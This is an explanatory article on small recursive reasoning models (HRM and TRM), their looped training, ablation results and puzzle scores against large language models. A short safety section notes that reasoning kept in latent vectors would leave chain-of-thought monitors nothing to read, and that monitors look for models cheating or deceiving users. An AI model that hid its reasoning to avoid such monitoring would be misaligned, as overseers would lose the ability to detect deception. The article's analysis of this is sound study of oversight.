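# Small recursive reasoning models and large language models: what the puzzle results mean for AI safety

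## Two ways for a model to reason, and the puzzles used to compare them

Small recursive reasoning models are neural networks that solve a puzzle by running the same few layers over their own internal state many times before answering. The two best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in June 2025 by Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), released that October by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's SAIL laboratory in Montréal. HRM has 27 million parameters, TRM has 5 to 7 million in its main versions, and both were trained only on puzzles. They scored well on Sudoku, mazes and a family of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, in some cases above large language models tens of thousands of times their size.

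A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network that produces text one piece at a time. Given a hard problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps first, and people can read them. HRM and TRM write nothing before the answer. A result about Sudoku became a subject in AI safety because these models are small and write out no steps.

### Parameters, layers and compute

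A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the network, a program runs it on examples, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation proceeds in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers (vectors), combines them with its weights, and passes new vectors on. The vectors that a network carries from one step of computation to the next make up its latent state. These vectors are not words, and no one decides in advance what they represent.

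Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a 2017 design whose layers let each position in the input draw on information from the other positions. HRM and most versions of TRM also use transformer layers, so the contrast here is between two ways of using similar layers.

Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Multiplying two vectors of 512 numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes 512 multiplications and 511 additions, or about a thousand FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used in training. In an ordinary network, this total depends mainly on the number of parameters and the amount of data, because each weight is used in a roughly fixed number of operations per piece of data. In a looped network, it also depends on how many times the network applies each weight. A weight applied forty times takes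 forty times the arithmetic but is still one parameter. These models are called "small" because they have few parameters, though they also take little compute to train.

Looping also increases a model's effective depth, which is the number of layers a computation passes through in sequence, counting repeated layers each time. In TRM, a refinement step is one full pass whose final state becomes the starting point of the next. TRM has only two layers, but it goes through them 21 times per refinement step, giving an effective depth of 42.

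Depth matters because some problems consist of steps that have to happen in order. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the paper that introduced HRM, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary transformers on hard Sudokus. Adding layers improved the results while adding width did not, but even very deep versions stayed far from solving the task. The paper also cites theoretical work that places fixed-depth transformers that answer without intermediate text in a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. On standard assumptions, such circuits are too weak for many problems that an ordinary program solves step by step.

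### One deduction, told twice

Suppose the third row of a Sudoku is missing the digits 2, 5 and 7, and its empty cells are in columns 1, 4 and 8. Column 1 already contains a 2 and a 7, and column 4 contains a 2.

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes as intermediate steps before its answer. For example, it might write, "Row 3 needs 2, 5 and 7. Column 1 has a 2 and a 7, so the first gap is 5. Column 4 has a 2, and 5 is gone, so the second gap is 7. That leaves 2 for the last gap." The model needs the 5 in the first gap to work out the second. Once it has written "the first gap is 5", those words become part of the input for everything it computes afterwards. This lets a network with a fixed number of layers carry out more steps in sequence than it has layers. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) cites an earlier result in which a prompt to think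 step by step raised accuracy on maths problems from around 20% to over 80%.

A recursive reasoner, which is a small network, makes the same deduction by applying one set of weights to its own latent state many times before giving its final answer. For a Sudoku, the state is a grid of vectors, one per cell. In TRM each vector has 512 numbers, so a grid holds 41,472. On the first pass, the network recomputes every vector from its old value, the printed clues and the vectors of the other cells. The vector for column 1 changes to a value that represents 5, because the clues exclude every other digit. The vectors for columns 4 and 8 remain ambiguous. On the second pass, the change in column 1 feeds into column 4, whose vector changes to represent 7, and on the third pass the vector for column 8 changes to represent 2. Printed partway through this process, the state would be a long table of decimals.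 A final layer then converts each vector into a digit.

Intermediate computation that happens in the latent state and never becomes text is called latent reasoning. The example above is greatly simplified. The other 78 cells change at the same time, and nobody has shown that a trained network makes one clear deduction per pass. When Wang and colleagues converted HRM's intermediate states into digits, they saw entries that broke the rules of Sudoku appear and later vanish, which looked to them more like trial and error with backtracking.

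Wang and colleagues prefer the table of decimals to chain of thought, which they call "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". They argue that one wrong written step can derail the rest, that models need a lot of data to learn to reason in writing, and that long texts are slow to produce. Ge and Liao grant that written reasoning is more transparent, but doubt that sentences suit every kind of problem. Sudoku supports their doubt, since people who solve hard puzzles mostly pencil small candidate digits into the cells and would find it tedious to narrate each elimination.

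### The puzzles

Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme because the usual collections were too easy. Even the puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution, tend to yield to direct deductions. They measured difficulty by the number of guesses that a fast conventional solver, tdoku, has to take back, and the new set averages 22 per puzzle, against 0.45 for a recent collection of handmade puzzles. The standard set-up provides 1,000 training puzzles and, by the count of Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, about 423,000 test puzzles. No test puzzle is a disguised copy of a training puzzle with, say, the digits swapped. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. (The figure of 1,000 needs a gloss. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained on 1,000 legal reshufflings of each puzzle, a practice known as data augmentation, so the network met far more than 1,000 grids.)

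In Maze-Hard, the model must find the shortest route through a maze on a 30×30 grid. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps, and used 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A route that reaches the goal gets no credit if it is even one step longer than the shortest path.

Conventional programs solve both tasks easily. The program tdoku solves the Sudokus, and a textbook search method finds the shortest paths. Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard test whether a network can learn such a procedure from examples of questions and answers alone.

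ARC-AGI is a different sort of test because the rule changes with every task. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving every object to the bottom. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure at most 30×30 and use up to ten colours, and the tasks require no language or knowledge of the world.

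A solver gets two attempts at each test grid and succeeds if either one matches the correct output in every cell, so it can try two interpretations of the rule. To choose its two attempts, HRM solves 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle (rotated, recoloured and so on), undoes the alterations in its answers and submits the two most common results.

The score also depends on which tasks the solver was given. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists four sets for the first version: 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private ones. Anyone can download the public sets and score their own system. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, keeps the semi-private tasks offline and uses them to verify claims. They are called semi-private because testing a company's closed model means sending the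 tasks to that company's servers. The Foundation uses the private set for its competitions.

A score on public tasks can overstate a system's ability in more than one way. A large language model may have seen the tasks during training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on puzzles has learned nothing from the web, but its designers can still try many variants and keep the one that does best on the public tasks. Hidden tasks guard against both problems. Still, a gap between two scores isn't always suspicious, because nobody calibrated the sets of ARC-AGI-1 to equal difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, some drop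 from the public to the semi-private set is to be expected.

HRM trains on a task's example pairs beforehand instead of receiving them alongside the test grid. A learned vector called a puzzle embedding then identifies the task for the model. TRM works the same way. Fitting a model's weights to the worked examples of the task it will face is called test-time training. Because HRM relies on this, testing it on hidden tasks requires training it again with those tasks' example pairs included.

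ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder, often by combining several of them or making one depend on context. Chollet and colleagues tested tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. They also matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them, so public and semi-private scores are in principle comparable. They generally treat scores below 5% as noise. The small models' published results on ARC-AGI-2 lie close to that threshold, which makes them hard to interpret.

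With ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the Foundation replaced static grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Scores depend on how many actions the system takes compared with a person. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. HRM and TRM both predate this version. As published, they turn one input grid into one output grid and cannot choose a move and learn from the result.

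The best current systems can do well on all of these versions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The leading language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

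### Earlier looping networks

Recurrent neural networks have used this kind of loop since the 1980s, applying the same weights at every step and carrying a hidden state forward. They had two persistent problems. The state tended to settle early, after which further steps changed nothing, and the standard training method had to store every intermediate state, so memory use grew with the number of steps.

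Later designs eased this limitation. Adaptive computation time let a recurrent network learn how many steps to spend on each input. The Universal Transformer of 2018 ran one block of transformer layers repeatedly, with a similar rule for when to stop. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun proposed in 2019, solve directly for the end point of such a loop. If repeatedly applying a layer *f* eventually leaves the state unchanged, that final state is a *z*\* for which *z*\* = *f*(*z*\*), and one can compute the training signal there without storing the intermediate states.

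HRM draws on both lines. ARC Prize notes that its outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, and Wang and colleagues justify their training shortcut with the mathematics of deep equilibrium models. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM ever reaches a fixed point, and built TRM so that it doesn't have to. The new result in 2025 was how well these networks performed with so few parameters and so few training puzzles.

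### Three questions for AI safety

After HRM's release, ARC Prize counted over 4 million views of discussions about it on X alone. TRM later won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. Wang and colleagues presented HRM as a step toward "general-purpose reasoning systems", a claim that raises three questions for people concerned with the risks of AI.

Developers and outside testers search chains of thought for signs that a model is cheating or deceiving its users, and automated monitors do the same at scale. This depends on legibility, which is how well a person or monitor can understand the model's intermediate steps, and on faithfulness, which is how closely the steps it shows match the ones that produced its answer. A chain of thought can be clear and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The HRM paper raised the question of whether a model's reasoning can be read, because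 it proposed latent reasoning as a replacement for written steps. If that replacement worked for general tasks, monitors would have no text to search.

Some laws and policies place duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a set amount, on the assumption that the most capable models also take the most compute to train. TRM looked like a counterexample. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC-AGI versions in about three days on four high-end graphics processors, and the Sudoku version generally took less than 36 hours on one. Those laws weren't written to cover Sudoku solvers, but compute thresholds could miss models that matter if the abilities regulators do care about could also be trained with so little compute.

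Much safety planning assumes a large, general model that learned from human writing and runs in the data centres of a few companies. Defences suited to such a model include guarding the weights, regulating the few developers and questioning the model in plain language. They would suit a powerful recursive reasoner badly, because its weights would take up less space than a short video, a hobbyist could train another, and a network trained on coloured grids could not answer questions in language. However, Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM and TRM can give only a single fixed answer to each question, which leaves them far short of the systems people worry about, which make plans and act on them.

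## How the small models compute an answer

HRM and TRM share the same basic loop. They differ in what they update on each pass and in how much of that computation the training procedure takes into account.

### HRM: a fast module and a slow module

HRM flattens the grid into a row of symbols, 81 of them for a Sudoku, and an input layer replaces each symbol with a vector of 512 numbers. The result, *x*, stays the same while the model works, so the clues remain available.

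Two modules then take turns. Each is a four-layer transformer with its own weights and its own latent state of one vector per cell. Wang and colleagues call the fast module L, for low level, and intend it for detailed computation. The slow module is H, for high level, and they intend it for abstract planning. (Nothing in the training asks either module to plan. They differ only in how often they run and what they receive.) The updates are:

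```
zL = L(zL + zH + x)
zH = H(zH + zL)
```

Here zL and zH are the two states, and the plus signs mean addition, number by number. L receives the clues directly, while H receives them only through zL.

In the published experiments, one refinement step runs the cycle L, L, H twice, for a total of six calls. An output layer then converts zH into digits without receiving zL.

The two speeds counter the tendency of recurrent networks to settle too early. As Wang and colleagues describe it, zL heads toward an equilibrium that depends on zH. When H runs, it changes zH, which shifts the equilibrium, and L then updates zL toward the new one. They call this hierarchical convergence.

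### The one-step gradient

The gradient measures how the error would change if a weight changed slightly. The standard way to compute it in a looped network is backpropagation through time, which works backwards through every pass of the loop, so its memory use grows with the number of passes. HRM's training goes back through only the last call of L and the last call of H and treats everything earlier as a constant, so its memory use stays the same however long the loop runs.

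This seems to discard most of the evidence, because the gradient doesn't reflect errors made in early calls. Wang and colleagues defend the shortcut with the mathematics of deep equilibrium models.

Let *F* be one full cycle, and suppose that zH has reached a fixed point *z*\*, so that *z*\* = *F*(*z*\*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights. Now change *θ* a little. The fixed point moves for two reasons: *F* itself is different, and so is the state that goes into it. In symbols:

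d*z*\*/d*θ* = ∂*F*/∂*θ* + *J* · d*z*\*/d*θ*

*J*, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each number in *F*'s output responds to each number in the incoming state. Collecting the terms gives

d*z*\*/d*θ* = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ · ∂*F*/∂*θ*

where *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The implicit function theorem guarantees this formula when *F* is smooth and *I* − *J* has an inverse. The history of the loop has dropped out, and only the final state matters.

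Inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so HRM uses a second shortcut. The inverse equals the series *I* + *J* + *J*² + *J*³ + … when that series converges. HRM keeps only the *I*, which is why the method is called the one-step gradient.

Suppose *J* is a single number instead of a matrix. If *J* is 0.1, the true factor is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, so replacing it with 1 makes the gradient only about 10% too small. If *J* is 0.9, the true factor is 10, so replacing it with 1 makes the gradient a tenth of its true size. When *J* is a matrix, the approximate gradient can also point in the wrong direction.

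So the argument requires a loop that has settled and a small *J*. Those conditions are in tension with hierarchical convergence. Near a fixed point, the remaining distance is multiplied by *J* on each cycle. If *J* is 0.1, one cycle covers nine tenths of the distance, and if *J* is 0.9, covering that much takes about 22 cycles. The approximation is therefore most accurate when the loop settles almost at once, which HRM's two speeds are designed to prevent.

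### Refinement steps and the halting signal

HRM takes at most 16 refinement steps. At the end of each step, the training program compares HRM's grid with the correct one and adjusts the weights. It then passes both states to the next step as fixed values, so no gradient flows back to the earlier step. Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision. Every step trains the model to bring whatever state it receives closer to the answer.

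Running all 16 steps on every puzzle would slow training, so HRM also learns when to stop. An extra output estimates two values from zH, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 if it isn't. The target for continuing is the higher of the two estimates at the next step, which requires running the model a second time. HRM stops working on a puzzle when the halting value is higher, though a randomly set minimum number of steps sometimes makes it continue. On Sudoku-Extreme, it averaged fewer than two steps per puzzle during training. This saves time only in training, because HRM runs all 16 steps at test time.

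### TRM: one network, an answer and a latent state

TRM keeps this outer loop but changes most of what happens inside it. Jolicoeur-Martineau observes that zH is the current answer in vector form, since the output layer converts it directly into digits, so she renames it *y*. The other state, zL, becomes *z*, the working material that leads to the next answer.

A single two-layer network updates both. It needs no label for the job at hand, because the clues *x* are in the sum when it updates *z* and missing when it updates *y*. In outline:

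```
y, z = fixed starting values
repeat up to 16 times:           # refinement steps
    x = embed(puzzle)
    repeat 3 times:              # cycles
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)   # update the latent state
        y = net(y + z)           # update the answer
    grid = decode(y)
    # in training only:
    adjust the weights, going back through the third cycle
    treat y and z as constants from here on
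    stop if the halting signal is positive
```

The first two cycles run without gradients and only bring *y* and *z* closer to the answer. Training then backpropagates through all seven calls of the third cycle. This does not require a fixed point, because the gradient through those seven calls is exact when the state at the start of the cycle is treated as a constant.

Halting is also simpler. The model uses a single number to predict whether the current grid is right, so it no longer needs a second run. The outline simplifies how batches work, which Glass, Zhang and Swoboda explain in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). A batch has a fixed number of slots, and when work on one puzzle stops, a new puzzle takes its slot with fresh states. As a result, the batch contains puzzles at different stages.

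### One Sudoku, step by step

Jolicoeur-Martineau prints this puzzle as an example from Sudoku-Extreme:

```
. . . | . . . | 8 3 1
. 9 . | . 6 8 | . 7 .
. . . | 3 . 5 | . . .
------+-------+------
. 6 8 | . . . | . . .
. . . | . . 6 | . . 2
7 4 . | . . . | . . 3
------+-------+------
. . . | . . 9 | . . 4
2 . . | . 4 . | . 1 .
6 . . | . 2 . | . 5 7
```

The right-hand column is missing 5, 6, 8 and 9. The second row already has 6, 8 and 9, so its gap must be 5. The fourth row has 6 and 8, and the column now has a 5, so the fourth row's gap must be 9. Only 6 and 8 are left. The top right box already contains an 8, so the 6 goes in the third row and the 8 goes in the eighth.

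TRM could find these digits as follows. At the start, *x* holds the clues, while *y* and *z* hold values unrelated to this puzzle. The clues alone determine the 5, so the first update of *z* can find it. The second update can use the 5 to find the 9, the third can find the 6, and the fourth can find the 8. After the sixth update, the network runs without the clues and uses *z* to update *y*.

Most of the grid is harder than this column, so *y* would now contain four good digits and many poor guesses. The second cycle starts with those guesses in the sum, so two 7s in one row can count as evidence of a mistake. After the third cycle, the output layer produces a complete grid. If that grid has mistakes, the next refinement step continues from the same *y* and *z*.

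This order is as idealised as the one in the earlier example, but Jolicoeur-Martineau checked which variable holds the answer. She got the solved grid when she decoded *y* from a trained model, but decoding *z* the same way gave nonsense, with a seventh row that begins 3, 3, 3. She compares *z* to a chain of thought, because without it the model would have no record of how it reached its current answer.

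### What the ablations support

Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that HRM's training relies on a fixed point that the model is unlikely to reach, and that two networks do the work of one. She also thought that the appeals to biology made it hard to tell which parts of the design were helping, especially as the HRM paper had no ablation table. An ablation changes one component, retrains the model and compares the scores. She ran a series of them on TRM with Sudoku-Extreme:

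| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting method | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for *z* and *y* | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers, three updates of *z* per cycle | 79.5% |
| *z* split into six states | 77.6% |
| Attention layers | 74.7% |
| Two cycles, two updates of *z* in each | 73.7% |
| One state in place of *y* and *z* | 71.9% |
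| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

HRM itself scored 55.0%.

The table gives one result per version and doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with a slightly different recipe. At their best points the two runs solved 88.4% and 88.1% of the puzzles, but by the end of training they had fallen to 70.0% and 84.6%. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, got only 79.1% from TRM on hardware with less memory and lower numerical precision. A one-point gap, like the one for the halting method, therefore means very little, and even a five-point gap should be treated with some caution. The 31-point gap for the one-step gradient is much less likely to be due to this kind of variation.

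HRM makes four network calls before applying an approximation that relies on both states having settled at a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that L runs only once between the first update of zH and that point. States carried over from earlier refinement steps have had longer to settle, but the average Sudoku got fewer than two refinement steps in training. Wang and colleagues show the changes in the states shrinking over time, but their example uses seven cycles of seven steps, while the models in their experiments used two cycles of two. Even in that example, the changes stay well above zero.

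Her ablation supports this. Giving TRM the one-step gradient lowers its score almost to HRM's. The shortcut therefore hurts performance, but the ablation doesn't show why. The fixed point might be missing, *J* might be large, or the network might simply learn more from seven calls than from two. She also tried replacing the recursion with a proper fixed-point solver, which should have made the theorem apply. Training got slower and the results got worse, and she concluded that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

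HRM also has trouble with fixed points on nearly solved puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that once HRM had solved a hard Sudoku, later steps left the answer unchanged. But on nearly solved puzzles, such as those missing one row, it kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed when only one cell was blank. Ren and Liu attribute this to the one-step gradient. Since no gradient connects the refinement steps, each step is trained to get from a very hard puzzle to its solution, and the model gets little practice at leaving a correct answer unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles fixed the failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

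Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, think convergence still matters in a looser sense. They accept that the state may never stop moving, but argue that it often moves toward an attractor, a region that draws in nearby states and holds them, and that a model does well when its attractors correspond to correct answers. This claim is weaker than the one HRM's theorem needs. A state that circles inside a small region can give a steady answer, but the gradient formula doesn't apply to it.

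Two groups have tried to make the loop settle into a stable state. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that iterates until its state has almost stopped changing. Training backpropagates through only the last few iterations. According to Glass and colleagues, the model's published accuracy of 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme takes up to 35,000 network calls per puzzle, compared with 336 for TRM. When trained with the same data and budget as TRM, the method reached at most 71.1%.

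Es'kin and Smorkalov add penalties during training that push the answer state toward a stable equilibrium, and reach 93.7% accuracy with 5 million parameters. Calling the approach mathematically rigorous, as they do, overstates it, because full stability would require hundreds of conditions and they impose only the first. That condition makes the states around the equilibrium shrink in total volume, which can happen even while the volume stretches in one direction. They also changed other parts of the method, including the loss function and the noise in the updates. In one of their comparisons, the equilibrium penalty by itself raised accuracy from 84.1% to 84.9%.

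If no theorem determines how far back the gradient should go, the length has to be found by experiment. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) kept the loop fixed and varied only this length. The model is given an arithmetic expression with its operators hidden, along with the result, and must restore the operators. Training through the last two cycles, with two fast updates in each, gave 71.2% on results larger than any in training. Training through three cycles with one fast update in each covers the same number of calls, but it gave only 17.9% on the larger results, despite the best score on familiar ones, 99.6%. Full backpropagation wasn't best either. These were single runs on one task, but they are consistent with TRM's choice of an intermediate length, and they suggest that it matters which calls the gradient covers as well as how many.

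**The two networks.** Using separate networks for *z* and *y* lowers TRM's score by five points. It also doubles the parameters, from 5 to 10 million, so the ablation changes two things at once. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate networks of equal total size. Sharing did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separation did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, and the two were nearly even on arithmetic. One network is therefore enough, as the TRM paper claimed, but it isn't reliably better than two.

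Wang and colleagues modeled HRM's two speeds on the brain, where slow activity in higher regions guides faster activity in lower ones, and looked for a matching pattern in the model. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of states occupies. After training on Sudoku, it was 90 for zH and 30 for zL, a ratio of about 3. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. The two values were nearly equal in an untrained HRM, so training created the difference. But the researchers didn't compare HRM with a trained model that lacked the two modules, so the result can't show that the modules are needed. They call the evidence correlational.

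Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states without appealing to neuroscience. The model has to store its answer, *y*, and the reasoning that led to it, *z*, and it doesn't need a third state. Her results are consistent with this, since the model scored lower with one state (71.9%) or with *z* split into six (77.6%) than with two states.

A later result from Glass and colleagues partly contradicts this. They built a version with one state, the same number of parameters and the same compute. It reached 92.1% at its best and 91.2% at the end of training. Different parts of its state change at different speeds. At each call, the fastest of the 512 channels take on the network's new output entirely, while the slowest move only 1/49 of the way toward it. The output layer receives the slower half. Without this averaging of old values and new output, the model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles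 but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. With one speed for all channels, it solved 81.9% of the test puzzles.

A model therefore doesn't need separate states for the answer and the reasoning. Combining fast and slow paths does seem to help, which lends some support to HRM's design. Glass and colleagues think the slow path acts as a filter that makes memorising the training puzzles harder, because whatever the network computes has to persist over many calls before it can affect the answer.

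### Effective depth

For a full run, effective depth is the layers per call, times the calls per cycle, times the cycles per refinement step, times the refinement steps:

```
HRM:  4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384
TRM:  2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672
```

TRM has a quarter of HRM's layers (two, against four in each of two modules) and 1.75 times its effective depth.

These figures describe a full run at test time. In training, the loop ends long before the sixteenth step for most Sudokus, and the gradient covers only 8 layers at a time in HRM and 14 in TRM. This keeps memory use manageable. Huang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train an ordinary network with 256 distinct layers on the same puzzles.

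Jolicoeur-Martineau's other experiments suggest that greater depth isn't why TRM beats HRM. She trained both models with different numbers of cycles and updates. The smallest TRM, with a single cycle and two updates of *z*, solved 63.2% of the puzzles, while no version of HRM solved more than 62.3%, including versions many times deeper. TRM's own accuracy peaked at the standard setting of 42 layers per refinement step and fell to 84.2% at 72 layers.

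Extra refinement steps at test time can raise accuracy without further training. Huang and colleagues trained a TRM-style model to start from random states and cope with noise. Increasing its refinement steps from 16 (672 layers) to 64 (2,688 layers) raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%.

### Why a larger network did worse

TRM scored 79.5% with four layers, eight points lower than with two. The four-layer version had twice as many parameters (10 million), but its effective depth was about the same (48 layers per step, compared with 42) because Jolicoeur-Martineau halved the number of updates of *z*. She also tried a mixture of experts, a common way to add parameters without much extra computation, and accuracy dropped sharply.

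This runs against the usual pattern, in which larger networks do better on new examples. The reason is probably the shortage of data. A network with many weights and only 1,000 puzzles to learn from can overfit, meaning that it fits the training answers through coincidences that don't hold in new puzzles. The reshuffled copies help less than their number suggests, because each has the same logical structure as its original. Reusing weights also leaves less room for memorising, because a layer that runs hundreds of times has to do something useful at every stage and can't specialise in one stage of one kind of puzzle, as a layer that runs once can.

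That account is plausible. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting explains why recursion helps so much more than a larger and deeper network, but she writes that she has "no theory to back this."

Huang and colleagues have since tested this almost directly. They compared a network of 42 distinct blocks, with 105.6 million parameters, to one that runs 2 blocks 21 times, with 5 million parameters, so both pass through 42 blocks. The two did about equally well on the training puzzles, at 93.8% and 94.5%, but on new puzzles the large network solved 2.6% and the looped one 32.6%. Since depth and training accuracy match, the difference lies in what the networks learned from the same examples, as we would expect from overfitting. Adding refinement steps and halting accounted for most of the further rise to 84.8%. Halting lowered accuracy on the training puzzles from 99.3% to 82.2%, but raised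 it on new ones. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that halting stops the model from working on easy puzzles before it can overfit to them, which leaves more time for hard ones.

The explanation also predicts that a larger network will no longer do worse when training data are plentiful. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 13.6 million parameters on the full Sudoku collection of about 3.8 million puzzles, and it solved 98.4% of the test puzzles. They also changed the training recipe, so the result can't be attributed to the data alone. Increasing the network to eight layers gave no consistent gain across their tasks.

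Parameter count can't fully explain the results, though. In the runs by Glass and colleagues, TRM overfitted late in training even with 5 million parameters, improving on its training puzzles while getting worse on new ones. Shrinking the network also has limits. In Es'kin and Smorkalov's tests, TRM with attention layers and about half a million parameters scored only 23.8%, although their own model scored 85.4% with half as many parameters.

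The best design also depends on the puzzle. For Sudoku, TRM replaces attention with a layer that uses fixed weights to combine each cell with every other. This layer needs few parameters for 81 cells, and it raised accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points. For a maze's 900 cells, the same layer increases the network to 19 million parameters, and that version solved none of the test mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this partly to excess capacity, and uses attention for mazes and ARC-AGI.

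## Puzzle scores of small and large models, and whether the comparison is fair

The claim that a tiny network can beat a large language model rests largely on two tables that Jolicoeur-Martineau published with TRM in October 2025. Combined, they give these scores, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
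| TRM without attention | 5M (Sudoku), 19M (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary transformer, same puzzles | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | unknown | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort (OpenAI) | unknown | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | unknown | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
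| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.7T | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 with custom software | 1.7T | – | – | 79.6 | 29.4 |

TRM has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek R1, which solved no Sudokus and no mazes. Neither did Claude 3.7 or o3-mini. (Those zeros come from the HRM paper.)

The best language models were already ahead of TRM on ARC when the TRM paper came out. TRM beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both versions, but Grok 4 beat TRM by 22 points on ARC-AGI-1 and scored twice as high on ARC-AGI-2.

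TRM's lead over Gemini on ARC-AGI-2 is also very small. The public evaluation set has 120 tasks, so the gap between 7.8% and 4.9% is three or four tasks. TRM's score varies by more than that when it is retrained. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reports 9.7% for the same design, while Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 2.5%.

### What each side had to work with

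For the Sudoku test, TRM trained only on solved Sudokus, while the language models trained on an enormous range of text and then received a puzzle in a prompt. Whether that is unfair depends on what one concludes from the scores. They show that these early-2025 language models couldn't work through very hard Sudokus in text, despite all the Sudoku guides on the web. But TRM and the language models also differ in size, training data and form of answer, so the scores can't show that reasoning in a latent state is better than reasoning in words.

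The ordinary transformer in the table is better evidence for looping. It trained on the same puzzles as HRM and still scored zero, so specialised training isn't enough by itself. More data helps only somewhat. In tests by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, an ordinary transformer trained on the full collection instead of 1,000 puzzles reached 18.3% on Sudoku, while their looped network reached 98.4%.

A matched test would use a language model fine-tuned on the same puzzles. Shakhvalieva and colleagues instead ran two open Qwen models as released, and the newer one, Qwen3.6-27B, solved no Sudokus and no mazes. These results are surprising enough to check against the rest of the table, where the same model also scored 0% at restoring the missing operators in arithmetic expressions.

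The shortest of those expressions have two operators, which allow only 16 possible answers, so random guessing should get a few right. A score of zero suggests that the model failed partly on the format of the answer, or ran out of room for it. The paper doesn't describe the prompts.

A maze in Maze-Hard can have several shortest routes, but its answer key contains only one, and the others count as wrong. Sghaier and colleagues found that TRM's score rises from 83.8% to 90.8% when any shortest route counts. The rule probably hurts language models more, since a network trained on a thousand answer keys can learn which of the shortest routes the maze generator tends to output. But the rule is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

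The ARC columns mix scores from two test sets. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* that the small models were scored on the public evaluation tasks and the language models on the semi-private ones. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, only semi-private results count as verified.

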